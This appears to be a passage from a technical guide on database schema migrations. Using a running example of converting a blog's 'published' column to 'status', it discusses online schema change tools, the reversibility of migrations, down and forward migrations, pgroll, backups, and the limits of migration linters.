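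gh-ost also allows a rehearsal. In its test mode, it runs the migration on a replica, stops replication, swaps the tables and swaps them back. This leaves two tables frozen at the same moment for engineers to compare. GitHub set aside several replicas that served no visitors and ran such tests on them continuously, covering every production table, including some of hundreds of gigabytes. Each test made a trivial change that left the structure as it was, then computed a checksum over all the data in both tables, which should be identical. GitHub completed thousands of these before it first used the tool on a main server, and GitHub still describes the practice in the tool's current documentation.

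Matching checksums are good evidence that the tool copies data faithfully, but not that a particular change is right, because the test change does nothing. GitHub acknowledges that a migration on a replica only approximates one on the main server, so the rehearsal gives limited information about load.

### Instant changes

Newer versions of MySQL can make some changes without copying anything. The engineer adds a clause to the command:

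```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status varchar(10), ALGORITHM=INSTANT;
```

MySQL then changes only the table's description, as PostgreSQL does when it adds a column. If the change doesn't qualify, the command fails. PlanetScale gives these examples:

| Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|
| adding or dropping a column, with some exceptions | changing a column's type |
| changing or dropping a default value | adding a column with a computed default |
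| changing the permitted values of an ENUM column (one with a fixed list of values) | adding or dropping an index or a foreign key |
| | lengthening a text column of type VARCHAR |
| | allowing or forbidding empty values |

So on MySQL, steps 1 and 6 for "posts" can usually be instant, while making "status" mandatory still needs a ghost table.

An instant change also needs a brief exclusive lock. PlanetScale gets it by terminating every query and transaction that holds a lock on the table, which can cause a burst of errors if the table is busy. With PostgreSQL's lock timeout, the schema change fails instead and the queries keep running. Which is better depends on the site. Visitors may not notice a failed query that the program retries, but the analyst would lose a report that had nearly finished.

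PlanetScale also can't hold an instant change before it takes effect or revert it afterwards. This matters little for an added column, but a team may well prefer the slow method for step 6. According to GitHub's *Releases*, version 1.1.6 of gh-ost can try an instant change first, but only if the engineer turns that option on.

### Foreign keys and other limits

Ghost tables work badly with foreign keys, constraints that require a value in one table to exist in another. The blog might have a "comments" table in which every row must refer to an existing post. When a tool renames "posts" and puts the ghost table in its place, MySQL's constraint follows the original table under its new name, so comments would refer to a table the blog no longer uses. According to Vitess, this problem is inherent to every tool of this kind, whether or not it uses triggers.

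pt-online-schema-change won't alter a table that foreign keys refer to unless the engineer chooses a method for handling them. One method rebuilds the constraint on "comments", which can take a long time if there are many comments. The other, "drop_swap", drops the original "posts" before renaming the ghost table, so for a moment "posts" doesn't exist and queries to it fail.

A third setting, "auto", lets the tool choose between the two. Percona's *Don’t Auto pt-online-schema-change for Tables With Foreign Keys* explains that it picks "drop_swap" when the referring table is large. In kenwagatsuma.pages.dev's *pt-osc --alter-foreign-keys-method's drop_swap fallback issue*, an engineer traced unexplained request failures during migrations to this fallback, which had caused downtime on the large tables that people use the tool for.

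gh-ost has narrower limits. Bytebase's *Online schema migration for MySQL*, a guide to running gh-ost from Bytebase's own product, requires a primary key (a column that identifies each row) and excludes tables with foreign keys or triggers. A team that keeps "published" and "status" in agreement with a trigger would therefore have to remove it before using gh-ost on "posts" this way.

PlanetScale now supports foreign keys if the customer enables them, but its deploy requests don't check existing rows when they add a foreign key. For example, comments on posts that no longer exist would stay in the table, whereas standard MySQL would reject the new constraint.

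PostgreSQL 19 has a built-in ghost-table operation, REPACK (CONCURRENTLY). TecAdmin's *PostgreSQL 19 Released* dates the release to 19 November 2026. According to a comment in its source file, *repack.c*, the command copies the table, collects the changes that programs make in the meantime, applies them to the copy, and swaps the two under a brief strict lock.

But REPACK only rebuilds a table in its existing form, so it can't change a column's type. It would be useful for "posts" after step 6, to recover the space that "published" occupied. TecAdmin's test shrank a table from 7.5 to 3.1 megabytes, but a table that small doesn't show how the command performs on a large one under load. Snowflake's *PostgreSQL 19 Delayed* (2026) reported in September that late changes had limited concurrent repacking to one process at a time.

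### Why the program still needs its own steps

Lock timeouts, concurrent builds and ghost tables keep a table usable during a change, but Farries notes that an incompatible schema can still break the application.

A team could ask gh-ost to add "status" and drop "published" in a single run. Visitors would notice nothing during the hours of copying, but after the cut-over, every instance of version A would fail at its next query for "published". The new column would also be empty, because gh-ost copies only the columns that the two tables share and has no rule for turning true into "public".

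Postponing the cut-over wouldn't help, because no moment during a rolling deployment suits both versions. Versions B and C are still necessary, and so is the backfill. (Farries's company, Xata, makes a tool called pgroll that tackles both problems by showing programs the old and new schemas at once.)

Some changes, such as adding an index, need only the tool, because a query returns the same rows with or without the index. For other changes, the tool performs one step of the sequence, and the team has to decide when to take that step. In step 6, for example, gh-ost could prepare a table without "published" while a few servers were still running version C. The engineer should complete the cut-over only after confirming that every server runs version D, which gh-ost cannot check.

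## When can a migration be undone without losing data?

A step in a migration is reversible if the team can restore the old structure with every value it held and every value written since the change. Two common remedies don't achieve this. Adding a dropped column back doesn't recover its old values. Restoring last night's backup recovers them but loses anything written after the backup.

For "posts", whether the migration can be undone without losing data depends on two conversions. The forward conversion, f, maps false to draft and true to public, and the backward conversion, g, maps draft to false and public to true. The old values survive a round trip because g(f(x)) = x for both of them. The new values survive only if f(g(y)) = y for every y. That holds for draft and public but not for members, because g(members) has to be true or false, and f then turns it into public or draft. No script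 can avoid this loss, because a column with two possible values can't distinguish three.

The missing case does no harm as long as no post is members-only. So the team can't tell from the script alone whether a step is reversible. The answer also depends on what people have stored since the script ran.

### The test at each step

Suppose a team wants to return to version A and the "published" column.

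| Latest step completed | How to return to "published" | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "status" added | drop "status" | nothing |
| 2. B deployed, or 3. backfill done | deploy A, then drop "status" | nothing |
| 4. C deployed | deploy B, then A, then drop "status" | nothing |
| 5. D deployed, no members-only posts yet | deploy C, recompute "published", then continue as after step 4 | nothing |
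| 5. D deployed, some members-only posts | the same | which posts were members-only |
| 6. "published" dropped | add "published" again, then continue as after step 5 | the same as after step 5 |

Dropping "status" at the end matters if the team plans to try again. If the column stayed, A would keep changing "published" without updating "status", and the next backfill would skip the changed rows because they already have a "status" value.

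The return gets harder at step 5, when dual writing stops. Version D publishes a post by setting "status" to public, and "published" remains false. If the team went straight back to B, that post would disappear from the site. Posts created through D would have no value in "published" at all. The correct values are still in the database, but in the other column, so the team has to run the backfill in the opposite direction. It deploys C first, so that every copy of the program writes both columns again, and then runs this in batches:

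```sql
UPDATE posts SET published = (status = 'public')
WHERE id > 0 AND id <= 5000
  AND published IS DISTINCT FROM (status = 'public');
```

Once every batch has run, B can safely read "published". If members-only posts exist, the same statement sets "published" to false for them. Hiding these posts is safer than showing them to everyone, but B could make the mistake permanent. If B writes both columns on every save, correcting a typo in a members-only post would change its "status" to draft.

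Barnett claims that with expand, migrate and contract, "at any step of the process, you can rollback without data loss". That is true up to step 4. After step 5, you can still return to C without losing data, provided that C can handle any members-only posts, but returning directly to the old column can lose data. Barnett's example moves a count of stars from a table "star" to a table "repo", and deletes "star" a few days after programs stop writing to it. During those days the old table still exists, but its counts are going out of date.

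The team can recompute "published" from "status" after dropping it from "posts" in step 6, but most dropped columns can't be recomputed from the remaining data. If the blog replaced the exact time of publication with only the date, dropping the old column would permanently destroy the hours and minutes.

So the point of no return depends on whether the old or the new structure can hold more information. If the new one can, as with "status", the point comes when someone first stores a value that the old one can't hold. Otherwise, it comes when the team deletes the old structure. A team can postpone either, for example by keeping "members" out of the authors' menu for a few days after deploying D, but not forever, since members-only posts are the reason for the change.

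### Down migrations

Many migration tools let programmers write a down migration, a script that undoes a given migration, at the same time as the migration itself. A simple one for step 6 would be:

```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN published boolean;
```

This restores the column but leaves it empty in all 10 million rows. The down migration for step 1 drops "status" and everything in it. Atlas (2024), which makes a migration tool, points out that applying the original migration again wouldn't bring those values back.

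Ruby on Rails, a web framework, can reverse many migrations automatically. Its guide *Active Record Migrations* tells programmers to raise an IrreversibleMigration error in the down script of any migration that destroys data, so that anyone who tries to revert it gets a message that it can't be done.

Rails also raises this error by itself when it doesn't know how to reverse a migration, whether or not data would be lost. Code with Rails' *The Ultimate Rails Migration Guide* shows the error appearing when someone reverts a migration that removes a column without stating its type, which Rails needs to create the column again. If the programmer states the type, Rails raises no error and creates an empty column. The blog post *Irreversible Rails Migrations* therefore has the programmer raise the error by hand for such a migration, because it destroys data. In the example in Ruby on Rails' *ActiveRecord::IrreversibleMigration*,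 Rails raises the error for a migration that uses raw SQL to add a constraint on the length of postcodes, although removing a constraint loses no data.

A down migration can also delete too much. The Rails guide has an example migration that adds five sample products to a table, with a down script that deletes every product. On a developer's laptop, where the table holds only the samples, the script deletes just those five. If a shop has since added 3,000 products of its own, reverting the migration would delete those too.

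Flyway, another widely used migration tool, calls these scripts undo migrations. *Undo migrations*, by Flyway's maker Redgate, says they work for schema changes but not so well for data changes, and that restoring deleted data in a script is difficult unless the data never changes. Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* adds that keeping data written since the migration is a separate problem, which hardly matters in development but does in production.

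Undo scripts also work poorly for migrations that fail halfway. PostgreSQL can usually run a whole migration in one transaction, so a failure leaves nothing to undo. MySQL can't do this for schema changes. If the seventh of ten statements fails, the first six remain in effect, but the undo script was written to reverse all ten. In an example from Atlas, a migration adds only one of two intended columns, and the down script then fails because it tries to remove both.

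Atlas describes another obstacle in automated deployments. To return to an earlier release, a deployment system fetches that release's files, which can't include the down script for a later migration because it didn't exist yet.

Teams seem to use down migrations rarely in production, though exactly how often is unclear. The Atlas article describes projects with thousands of down migrations, none of which its writer ever ran on a real environment. Atlas also interviewed "countless" engineers and found only one team that routinely used them in production, and that team was unhappy with the results. These anecdotes come from a company with a competing product, which it announces in the same article. But OpenStack's *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations*, a proposal from an open-source cloud project with no such interest, reached a similar conclusion. It cited minimal testing, a lack of demand,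 and data changes that were difficult or impossible to reverse. It proposed that the project stop accepting down scripts and that anyone who needed to go back restore a known good copy of the database.

Atlas's replacement is a command that works out the undo from the current state of the database when it is run, which solves the problem of half-finished migrations. By default, the command checks that a table or column is empty before dropping it. On "posts", it could undo step 1 immediately after the column was added, but the check would fail once B had written a single "status". The check is stricter than necessary here, since every "status" at that stage is also recorded in "published", but it prevents the usual data loss. The command can't bring back old values, though. In one of Atlas's examples, it restores the dropped column "account_name" without any of the names.

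### Rolling forward

A team can write a new migration that returns the schema to its earlier form instead of running a down migration. Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* calls this rolling forward. If version 4 of the schema was a mistake, rolling back returns the database to version 3, while rolling forward creates version 5 with the same structure as version 3.

Redgate generally recommends rolling forward on live databases. Rolling forward is simpler and keeps a complete record of changes to the database, which some companies need for audits. The new migration also goes through the normal release procedure, so somebody has a chance to review it. Redgate makes an exception for a script so harmful that no other database should ever run it. In that case the team should roll back and delete the script, so that it doesn't run again when someone sets up a new test server. Rolling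 back is also acceptable if the site is still offline after the migration, because nobody has written any new data.

Prisma supports only the forward approach. Its *Rollbacks and recovery* says there is no command for migrating down, and defines a rollback as "one more migration". It distinguishes rollback from recovery, which means fixing the cause of a migration that failed partway and running it again.

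A forward migration that adds "published" again creates an empty column, just as a down migration would, unless the team fills it from another source. Redgate even suggests copying the undo script, if one exists, into the new migration. The advantage of a forward migration is that the team writes it after the fault has appeared and can take account of what is actually in the table.

### Keeping the old table up to date

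Vitess, the MySQL system from the previous section, can undo a schema change in a way that no script can, because it keeps the original table. Like other online schema change tools, it fills a ghost table and swaps it with the original. Most such tools then do nothing more with the original, but Vitess can bring it up to date with everything written since the swap.

Guevara and Noach, in *Behind the scenes*, explain how PlanetScale's hosted service uses this. If the blog ran there and carried out step 6, the process would go like this:

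1. The service builds a ghost table without "published" and copies the posts into it.
2. At the cut-over it briefly holds back writes, notes the exact position in the log of changes, and swaps the two tables. Both contain the same posts at that moment.
3. Programs now use the new table. The service applies each change they make to the old table, which still has "published".
4. If an engineer clicks "Revert changes", the service swaps the tables again.

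The second swap takes seconds because there is nothing to copy. A post written before the cut-over gets its old "published" value back and keeps any correction its author has since made to the title. A post written after the cut-over comes back with "published" empty, because no program was storing a value there. In Guevara and Noach's example, a user added after the change likewise has no job title after the revert, which they describe as something to clean up afterwards.

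PlanetScale allows a revert for 30 minutes after deployment. Vitess' *Revertible migrations* gives a limit of 24 hours for the open-source system, which starts applying writes made since the cut-over to the old table only when someone requests the revert. The work therefore depends on the amount of data written since the cut-over, not on the size of the table. Vitess drops a table by renaming it, so undoing the drop means renaming it back, with the data it held when it was dropped.

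Thirty minutes is enough to catch a mistake that breaks the site immediately, but not a monthly report that still reads "published" and fails two weeks later. A team that suspects such a program exists still has to search the query logs before the drop.

PlanetScale's *Revert a migration without losing data* promises "zero data loss", but the company's documentation lists exceptions. Some reverts fail because the new data doesn't fit the old schema:

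| Schema change | What people write afterwards | Why the revert fails |
|---|---|---|
| A text column grows from 10 to 50 characters | a value with more than 10 characters | the value is too long for the old column |
| A column no longer has to contain a value | a row with no value there | the old column requires one |
| A uniqueness rule is removed | two rows with the same value | the old table allows only one of them |
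| A mandatory column without a default is dropped | a new row | the old column requires a value, and there is none to put in it |

In all these cases, the service leaves the new schema in place to protect the data. The last case would apply to step 6 if "published" still had its NOT NULL constraint. The team relaxed that constraint before deploying D, so empty values don't block the revert. Vitess can't determine in advance whether a revert will succeed, because that depends on the data written in the meantime.

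Other reverts succeed but discard data. If the team reverts the addition of a column, PlanetScale doesn't keep what programs have written there. Undoing step 1 after members-only posts exist would therefore work without an error and delete the record of which posts were members-only. An engineer who has seen the service block a revert because a text value was too long for the old column could easily assume that it blocks every revert that would lose data.

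Reverting can also leave rows that refer to nothing. If the blog dropped the foreign key from "comments" to "posts" and then reverted, comments would remain for posts that were deleted in the meantime. PlanetScale can't revert instant changes, because there is no second table to swap back.

The mechanism fully restores the old values, which down migrations can't do. It preserves newer values only as far as the old schema can hold them, so "zero data loss" is an overstatement. The documentation's narrower wording elsewhere, that a revert keeps data "written to the original schema", is more accurate.

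### Two schemas at once

pgroll, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL, keeps the old schema in use until the team decides that it no longer needs it. According to Xata's *pgroll*, the tool creates two sets of views, one for the old schema and one for the new. Both read from the same physical table. Old copies of the program see a table "posts" with "published", and new copies see a table "posts" with "status".

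The engineer supplies two expressions, "up" and "down", which are the conversions f and g from the start of this section. For "posts" they would amount to:

```sql
-- up: computes "status" from "published"
CASE WHEN published THEN 'public' ELSE 'draft' END
-- down: computes "published" from "status"
status = 'public'
```

The command "pgroll start" adds the new column, fills it in batches with the "up" expression, and creates triggers. If an old program writes "published", a trigger uses "up" to set "status". If a new program writes "status", a trigger uses "down" to set "published". The team can then replace version A directly with D. Each new copy selects its schema through a PostgreSQL setting called the search path. This setting must last for the whole session, so Neon's *Zero downtime schema migrations with pgroll* warns that connection methods that don't keep a session open won't work.

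When no program uses the old schema, the engineer runs "pgroll complete", which drops the old column, the triggers and the old views. Until then, "pgroll rollback" can remove the new column and the new views. Pérez-Aradros Herce, in *Introducing pgroll*, describes a rollback as cancelling the migration, because the old schema is still in place. After "complete", pgroll cannot roll that migration back.

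Here is what happens to post 42 if the team rolls back after an author has used the new feature:

| Event | "published" | "status" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | false | no such column |
| "pgroll start" | false | draft |
| The author publishes through version A | true | public |
| The author restricts it to members through version D | false | members |
| "pgroll rollback" | false | no such column |

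No command failed, but after the rollback the post is a draft and the database has no record that it was for members. A rollback restores the structure but keeps any changes people have made to the rows, in whatever form "down" gave them. Neon's statement that a rollback returns the database to "its exact state" before the migration is therefore right only about the structure. Keeping the changes is better, since otherwise a rollback would discard every edit made since "start".

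Neon's example loses information when it copies old values into the new column. It makes a "description" column mandatory, and its "up" expression replaces missing descriptions with the text "No description provided". Its "down" expression copies the new value back unchanged. If a user opens a record in the new program and saves the form with that text in it, the old column gets the text too. After a rollback, nobody can tell whether the description was missing or someone typed those words.

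pgroll therefore guarantees that the old schema remains usable until "complete", and the engineer's two expressions determine how much survives a return to it. The tool can't always write these expressions for people. When it converts ordinary SQL migrations into its own format, it often leaves "TODO" markers where it can't infer "up" or "down", and Neon tells users to review the output every time. A reviewer can check the pair in the way this section began, by taking each value that the new column allows and asking what it becomes after a trip down and back up.

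### A formal guarantee, and what it costs

Before pgroll existed, researchers had proved that such round trips can be lossless. *Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) describes InVerDa, a prototype that, like pgroll, uses views and triggers to let one PostgreSQL database serve many schema versions at the same time. Developers describe each change in a small language, BiDEL, and InVerDa generates the views and triggers from that description.

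Each BiDEL operation has to include enough information to work in both directions. For example, dropping a column requires a function that supplies the missing value when a new program adds a row. In the paper's running example, a task list has a priority for each task. A phone app called Do! shows only the tasks with priority 1 and has no priority column. When someone adds a task in Do!, the system stores it with priority 1, so it appears correctly in the original program.

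The guarantee consists of the two conditions applied to "posts" above. Data from either version must be unchanged after the system converts it to the other version's structure and back. Herrmann and colleagues prove the guarantee for every operation in the language by writing the conversions as logical rules and simplifying them until only the original data remains. They also prove that the guarantee holds after programs insert, update or delete rows, and across chains of operations.

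InVerDa can preserve "members" even though a true/false column can't hold it, because it stores the extra information in auxiliary tables. For a members-only post, it would set "published" to false in "posts" and record in a separate table that this false means "members". New programs would read both tables and get the right value.

Old programs would still see a draft. The paper is explicit that its guarantee doesn't make everything written in one version readable in all the others. What it ensures is that no version loses its own data, wherever the system physically stores it. For a team returning to version A, that's still a big improvement. The site can't show members-only posts properly for a while, but the information is there when the team tries again. A team without InVerDa can get part of the benefit by saving a list before it goes back:

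```sql
CREATE TABLE members_only AS
SELECT id FROM posts WHERE status = 'members';
```

It has to stop authors from making more posts members-only before it takes this list, or the list will be incomplete. A fixed list also doesn't reflect later edits, so someone has to check it against the posts before using it.

Herrmann and colleagues wrote 359 lines of SQL by hand for one schema change to the task list, compared with three lines of BiDEL. Moving the stored data to the new structure took another 182 lines by hand and one in BiDEL. With 100,000 tasks, the code generated from BiDEL was at most about 4% slower than the hand-written code.

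The larger slowdown comes from translating between versions at all. Reading data through the version that matched the physical tables was up to twice as fast as reading it through the other, and the gap grew with more operations between the two. Writing to the newest version of the task list was 49 times faster when the stored tables matched that version than when they matched the Do! version. In a test with 171 historical versions of Wikimedia's database, read times differed by up to two orders of magnitude depending on which version the stored tables matched.

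These measurements come from a single-threaded test on one machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, so they are a poor guide to performance on a busy site, where triggers can also cause lock contention. The proofs cover tables and columns but leave constraints for future work, and relaxed constraints caused several of the failed reverts on PlanetScale. In 2019, *Toward Co-existing Database Schemas based on Bidirectional Transformation* still called coexisting schemas impractical with the database systems of the day. pgroll keeps the translation only for the length of one migration, so a team has to tolerate slower writes for, say, a week rather than for years.

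### Undoing several changes

A team that has to undo more than one migration should start with the latest. Suppose a price is 10. One migration adds a fee of 2, which makes it 12, and the next doubles it to 24. Halving and then subtracting 2 gives 10 again. Subtracting 2 first gives 22, and halving that gives 11. In this wrong order, both undo scripts still run without reporting an error, but they leave every price in the table wrong.

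Undoing schema changes in the wrong order more often causes an outright failure, because later changes depend on earlier ones. After the backfill, the team added an index and a constraint on "status". If it undid step 1 first, PostgreSQL would drop both along with the column, so the scripts for removing them would then fail.

The tools enforce this to different degrees. Sqitch, another migration tool, and Flyway's undo command both work back from the most recent change. Rails can do the same, but it also lets a programmer run the down script of any single migration, regardless of what came after it. Vitess is the strictest, since it can revert only the last successful migration on each table. If the blog dropped "published" at 10:00 and added a column for subtitles at 10:15, the team could revert the subtitles but not the drop. A revert counts as a migration itself, so reverting again would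 only bring back the subtitles column. To recover "published", the team would have to roll forward, adding the column in a new migration and filling it from "status".

This is a good reason not to start other changes to a table while the team might still need to undo the last one. With GitOps and similar practices, every merged change goes to production automatically, so a team can easily start another change by accident.

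Versions of the program also have to be rolled back in order. A team that finds a serious bug in C can't return directly to A, the last version everybody trusted, because A and C can't safely run side by side during a rollback either. The team has to go back through B and finish each deployment before it starts the next. Rolling back therefore takes as long as rolling out, so it helps to know beforehand how long one deployment takes.

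### Backups

A backup is the only one of these methods that works even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Redgate recommends having one whatever else a team does, since undo scripts can't recover a dropped table or column. But Redgate calls restoring a backup a "last resort" for a live database.

The simplest backup is a snapshot, a copy of the whole database at one moment. With point-in-time recovery, the system also keeps a log of later changes and can replay it up to a chosen moment. AWS lets users choose that moment to the nearest second. If somebody dropped a column at 14:00:00, the team could restore the database to its state at 13:59:59 instead of going back to the previous night's snapshot.

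If a team drops a column by mistake at 14:00 and notices at 16:00, a full restore to the moment before the drop discards two hours of work from every table, including new comments and payments that have nothing to do with the column. AWS lists potential data loss and long restore times among the drawbacks, and describes replaying critical transactions after the restore. The Backtrack feature in its Aurora database avoids the wait by rewinding the existing servers in seconds, but it still discards what people wrote after the mistake.

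It's usually better to restore the backup as a separate database and copy over only what is missing. Suppose the blog had dropped a column that it couldn't recompute, such as "published_at", the exact time of publication. The team would restore the database as of 13:59:59 on another server, copy its "posts" table into the live database under the name "posts_1359", and run:

```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN published_at timestamptz;

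UPDATE posts SET published_at = old.published_at
FROM posts_1359 AS old
WHERE posts.id = old.id
  AND posts.id > 0 AND posts.id <= 5000;
```

As with the backfill, the team commits the first command by itself and repeats the second for each batch of ids. The live table keeps everything written since 14:00, and the backup supplies the old values. The result is nearly the same as a revert in Vitess, with the same gap for posts created after the drop. Restoring from the backup takes longer, perhaps hours for a large database, but it works for as long as the team keeps the backup, even after the 30 minutes or 24 hours have passed.

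## What do migration linters catch, and what do they miss?

A migration linter checks migrations against rules before they run. The check takes seconds and can stop an engineer from locking the "posts" table or dropping a column by mistake, whereas restoring a backup may take hours. Linters are good at detecting commands that are often dangerous, but much worse at determining whether a particular command will be dangerous when it runs, because that depends on the table's data and on which programs are running, which the SQL doesn't show.

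### From SQL text to findings

Squawk, an open-source linter for PostgreSQL, parses a migration into a tree. An ALTER TABLE statement, for example, becomes a node with the table's name and the requested changes as its branches. Each rule is a function that searches the tree for one pattern, such as a CREATE INDEX without the word CONCURRENTLY. Line breaks and comments don't affect the result, though they might in a plain text search.

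When a rule matches, Squawk records the rule's name, a message, the position in the file and, where possible, a corrected version of the line. It then removes any findings suppressed by comments in the file and prints the rest in the order they occur.

Squawk 2.54.0 has 37 rule names in its source code, up from the 30 in docs.rs' *Enum Rule* for version 2.29.0, which was released in October 2025. Some rules concern style, such as which type to use for dates. Most of the others concern locks, effects on running programs, or data loss.

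### A bad migration of "posts"

Suppose an engineer tries to do the whole change in three lines:

```sql
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status text NOT NULL;
CREATE INDEX posts_status_idx ON posts (status);
ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published;
```

Squawk has a rule against each line, and another that applies to both ALTER TABLE commands.

| Line | Squawk's rule | Danger | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
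| 1 | adding-required-field | existing posts have no value for the column, and old copies of the program don't supply one | add the column empty, fill it, then make it mandatory |
| 2 | require-concurrent-index-creation | authors can't save anything until the build ends | add CONCURRENTLY |
| 3 | ban-drop-column | running programs may still use the column, and its values are lost | drop it in a later release |
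| 1 and 3 | require-timeout-settings | other queries queue behind a waiting ALTER TABLE | set time limits first |

For line 2, Squawk prints "During normal index creation, table updates are blocked, but reads are still allowed", followed by the same line with CONCURRENTLY inserted. The corrected line may still fail, because PostgreSQL can't build an index concurrently inside a transaction and many migration tools wrap every file in one. Squawk has a rule for this too, but the file contains no BEGIN, so the team has to turn on a setting that makes Squawk treat the file as part of a transaction.

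According to pg-migration-lint's *Rule Reference*, PostgreSQL rejects the command on line 1 if the table has any rows. The migration would therefore succeed on an empty test database but stop at that line on the live database, before doing any damage.

pg-migration-lint, another linter for PostgreSQL, offers two fixes. One is the safer form in the table above, and the other is to give the column a default value. An engineer in a hurry could take the second and deal with the other findings like this, in three files that each run in their own session:

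```sql
-- File 1
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
SET statement_timeout = '5s';
ALTER TABLE posts ADD COLUMN status text NOT NULL DEFAULT 'draft';

-- File 2
CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY posts_status_idx ON posts (status);

-- File 3
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
SET statement_timeout = '5s';
-- squawk-ignore ban-drop-column
ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published;
```

These files resolve every finding in the table, but the result is far worse than that of the original migration, which would have failed harmlessly. The corrected migration runs to the end, leaving all 10 million posts with the status "draft" and dropping the column that recorded which of them were public. The engineer removed every pattern the rules check for but skipped the step they were meant to encourage, which was to fill "status" from "published" and wait before dropping anything.

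### Three kinds of risk, and how linters rate them

The relevant linter rules guard against blocked tables, incompatible programs and lost data, which are also the risks in the five-line script at the start. pg-migration-lint has 52 rules and rates the severity of each finding from Info to Critical.

| Change | Risk | Severity in pg-migration-lint |
|---|---|---|
| Building an index without CONCURRENTLY | blocked table | Critical |
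| Renaming a column | incompatible programs | Info |
| Dropping a column | incompatible programs and lost data | Info |
| Dropping a table | incompatible programs and lost data | Minor |

These ratings mostly follow how long the database is busy. pg-migration-lint's explanation for the low rating of a dropped column is that the command is cheap for PostgreSQL and the risk lies in the application. That's accurate, but it produces an odd order. An engineer can cancel an index build that blocks writes, and nothing is lost, while nobody can cancel a dropped column once the transaction has committed. A team that lets only Critical findings stop a release would hold up the index and let the drop through. (DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, which deletes every table in a schema at once, does rate as Critical.)

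Other tools make similar choices. Liquibase's *ChangeDropColumnWarn* (2026) describes a check for dropped columns that is on by default, but its severity is Info and its exit code is 0, so it doesn't fail an automated build unless the team changes those defaults. Django Safe Migrations' *Rules Reference*, for the Python web framework Django, rates a dropped column as a warning and a blocking index build as an error.

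The migration tool Atlas separately reports the two problems with dropping a column. Atlas' *Lint* describes one check for data loss and a newer one for programs that will fail. Dropping an empty column loses no data but still breaks every program that selects it. A team that has already accepted the data loss may still need the warning about failing programs.

A migration can also lose data without breaking any program. After step 5, no version of the blog's program uses "published", so dropping the column breaks nothing but still removes the old values. *drop-column (US001)*, a rule of the linter pgrubic, sets two conditions for a drop, neither of which is visible in the SQL: clients must have stopped using the column, and the team must really want to discard its data.

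### What each design can see

Squawk works almost entirely from the text of the migration. It needs no database, so engineers can run it in an editor or before each commit, or have it comment automatically on proposed changes. But without a database, it treats nearly all tables alike. Its *Changelog* (2026) shows that it has begun to look beyond a single file, with a check added in March that takes earlier migrations into account when someone makes a column mandatory.

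pg-migration-lint goes further and replays the migration history to reconstruct the current schema. Suppose each post has a column "slug", the text that appears in its web address, and a migration from two years ago required every slug to be unique. A new migration that drops "slug" doesn't mention that rule. pg-migration-lint can report that the uniqueness rule will disappear along with the column, because it has already processed the older migration. It also gives no warning about an ordinary index build on a table created in the same set of files, since locking an empty table harms nobody. Atlas likewise compares schema versions, and it skips a dropped table that the same file created.

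A framework can check a migration as it runs, so nobody has to remember to run the check separately. This suits Rails and Django, where programmers write migrations in Ruby or Python and there are no SQL files for a linter to check. In Rails, the strong_migrations add-on stops an unsafe operation with an error. A programmer who has taken precautions can wrap the operation in a `safety_assured` block, which reviewers will see.

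The forum software Discourse, also built on Rails, has used a stricter version since 2018. According to the commit note in Discourse's *column_dropper.rb* (2018), developers can't drop columns or tables in ordinary migrations and must use separate routines that defer the drop. Of the tools here, this comes closest to enforcing the contract phase, because it delays drops by default.

Eugene, a tool for PostgreSQL, can run a migration on a temporary server and record the locks that each statement takes. Recording the locks from PostgreSQL itself avoids mistakes about which command takes which lock. But a test server usually has few rows and no traffic, so the run would show that line 2 blocks writes to "posts", not whether it blocks them for a millisecond or ten minutes.

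### What the migration doesn't contain

The simplest thing a text-only linter misses is table size. It gives the same finding for a plain CREATE INDEX on a 50-row table, where the command is fine, and on "posts", where it causes an outage. Atlas's *Safe DDL on Large Warehouse Tables* says that its linter checks whether a change destroys data or breaks compatibility, "not 'how much data does this rewrite'". Some linters can get part of this information elsewhere. pgfence (2026), for example, accepts statistics from a live database or a saved file. Even with those statistics, a linter can't rule out an analyst starting a 20-minute report just before the migration, so the migration still needs a lock timeout.

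A linter also can't check whether a backfill is correct. If someone swapped the two values in the CASE expression for "posts", the SQL would still be valid, but the blog would publish every draft and hide every public post. pg-migration-lint reports any UPDATE on an existing table because of locks and server load. Django Safe Migrations reports every data migration written in Python and gives advice on working in batches. Neither rule compares the old values with the new ones. The query in step 3 does this by counting mismatched rows, but it has to run against the real data.

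For expand and contract, the most important thing linters miss is the order of releases. In step 6, the same command, "ALTER TABLE posts DROP COLUMN published", is safe if every server has been running D for a week but breaks the site if one server still runs A. Atlas describes the problem as "invisible in the SQL" and lets teams on its paid plan attach a message to each dropped column, for instance asking the author to mark the column as deprecated and release that change first. A reviewer still has to check whether that release has reached production.

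Splitting the migration into separate files doesn't solve this problem. Each of Prisma's two migrations from the earlier example would look reasonable when linted on its own, but Prisma's production command could still apply both within a few seconds.

### Checking real use

Some of the missing information is available from the running system. PlanetScale warns engineers before they drop a recently queried table. Recent queries are better evidence of use than a search through the blog's code, because they include those from exports and notebooks that nobody remembered. The warning would help with Barnett's "star" table, which should receive no queries by the time the team deletes it.

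It would help less with "published". Programs query "posts" all day, so the table's activity doesn't show whether any of them use that column. The team would need the text of the queries, and even then a query that selects all columns wouldn't mention "published" by name. A monthly report may also be missing if it hasn't run recently.

Atlas suggests a different check on live data, which confirms that every value in a column is NULL before the migration drops it. This works well for a column that nobody ever used. On "posts" it would fail even after a flawless migration, since "published" still has its old values in nearly every row. The engineer could make it pass with this command:

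```sql
UPDATE posts SET published = NULL;
```

That would destroy the data the check protects before the column is dropped. For a column with old values, a better precondition is confirming that "published" and "status" agree in every row while both are in use, then saving a copy if the old values might be needed later.

### When the recommended fix is wrong

A migration linter's warning usually includes a suggested fix, and engineers will tend to trust it. Several of these fixes leave out the part of expand and contract that keeps data consistent.

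To rename a column, Django Safe Migrations recommends adding the new column, copying the data, and then deploying a program that writes to both columns and reads from the new one. On "posts", this would run the backfill before any dual writing and go directly from A to C, so posts published after the copying would disappear from the site. pg-migration-lint's recipe for a rename goes from the backfill to updating the application, with no dual write.

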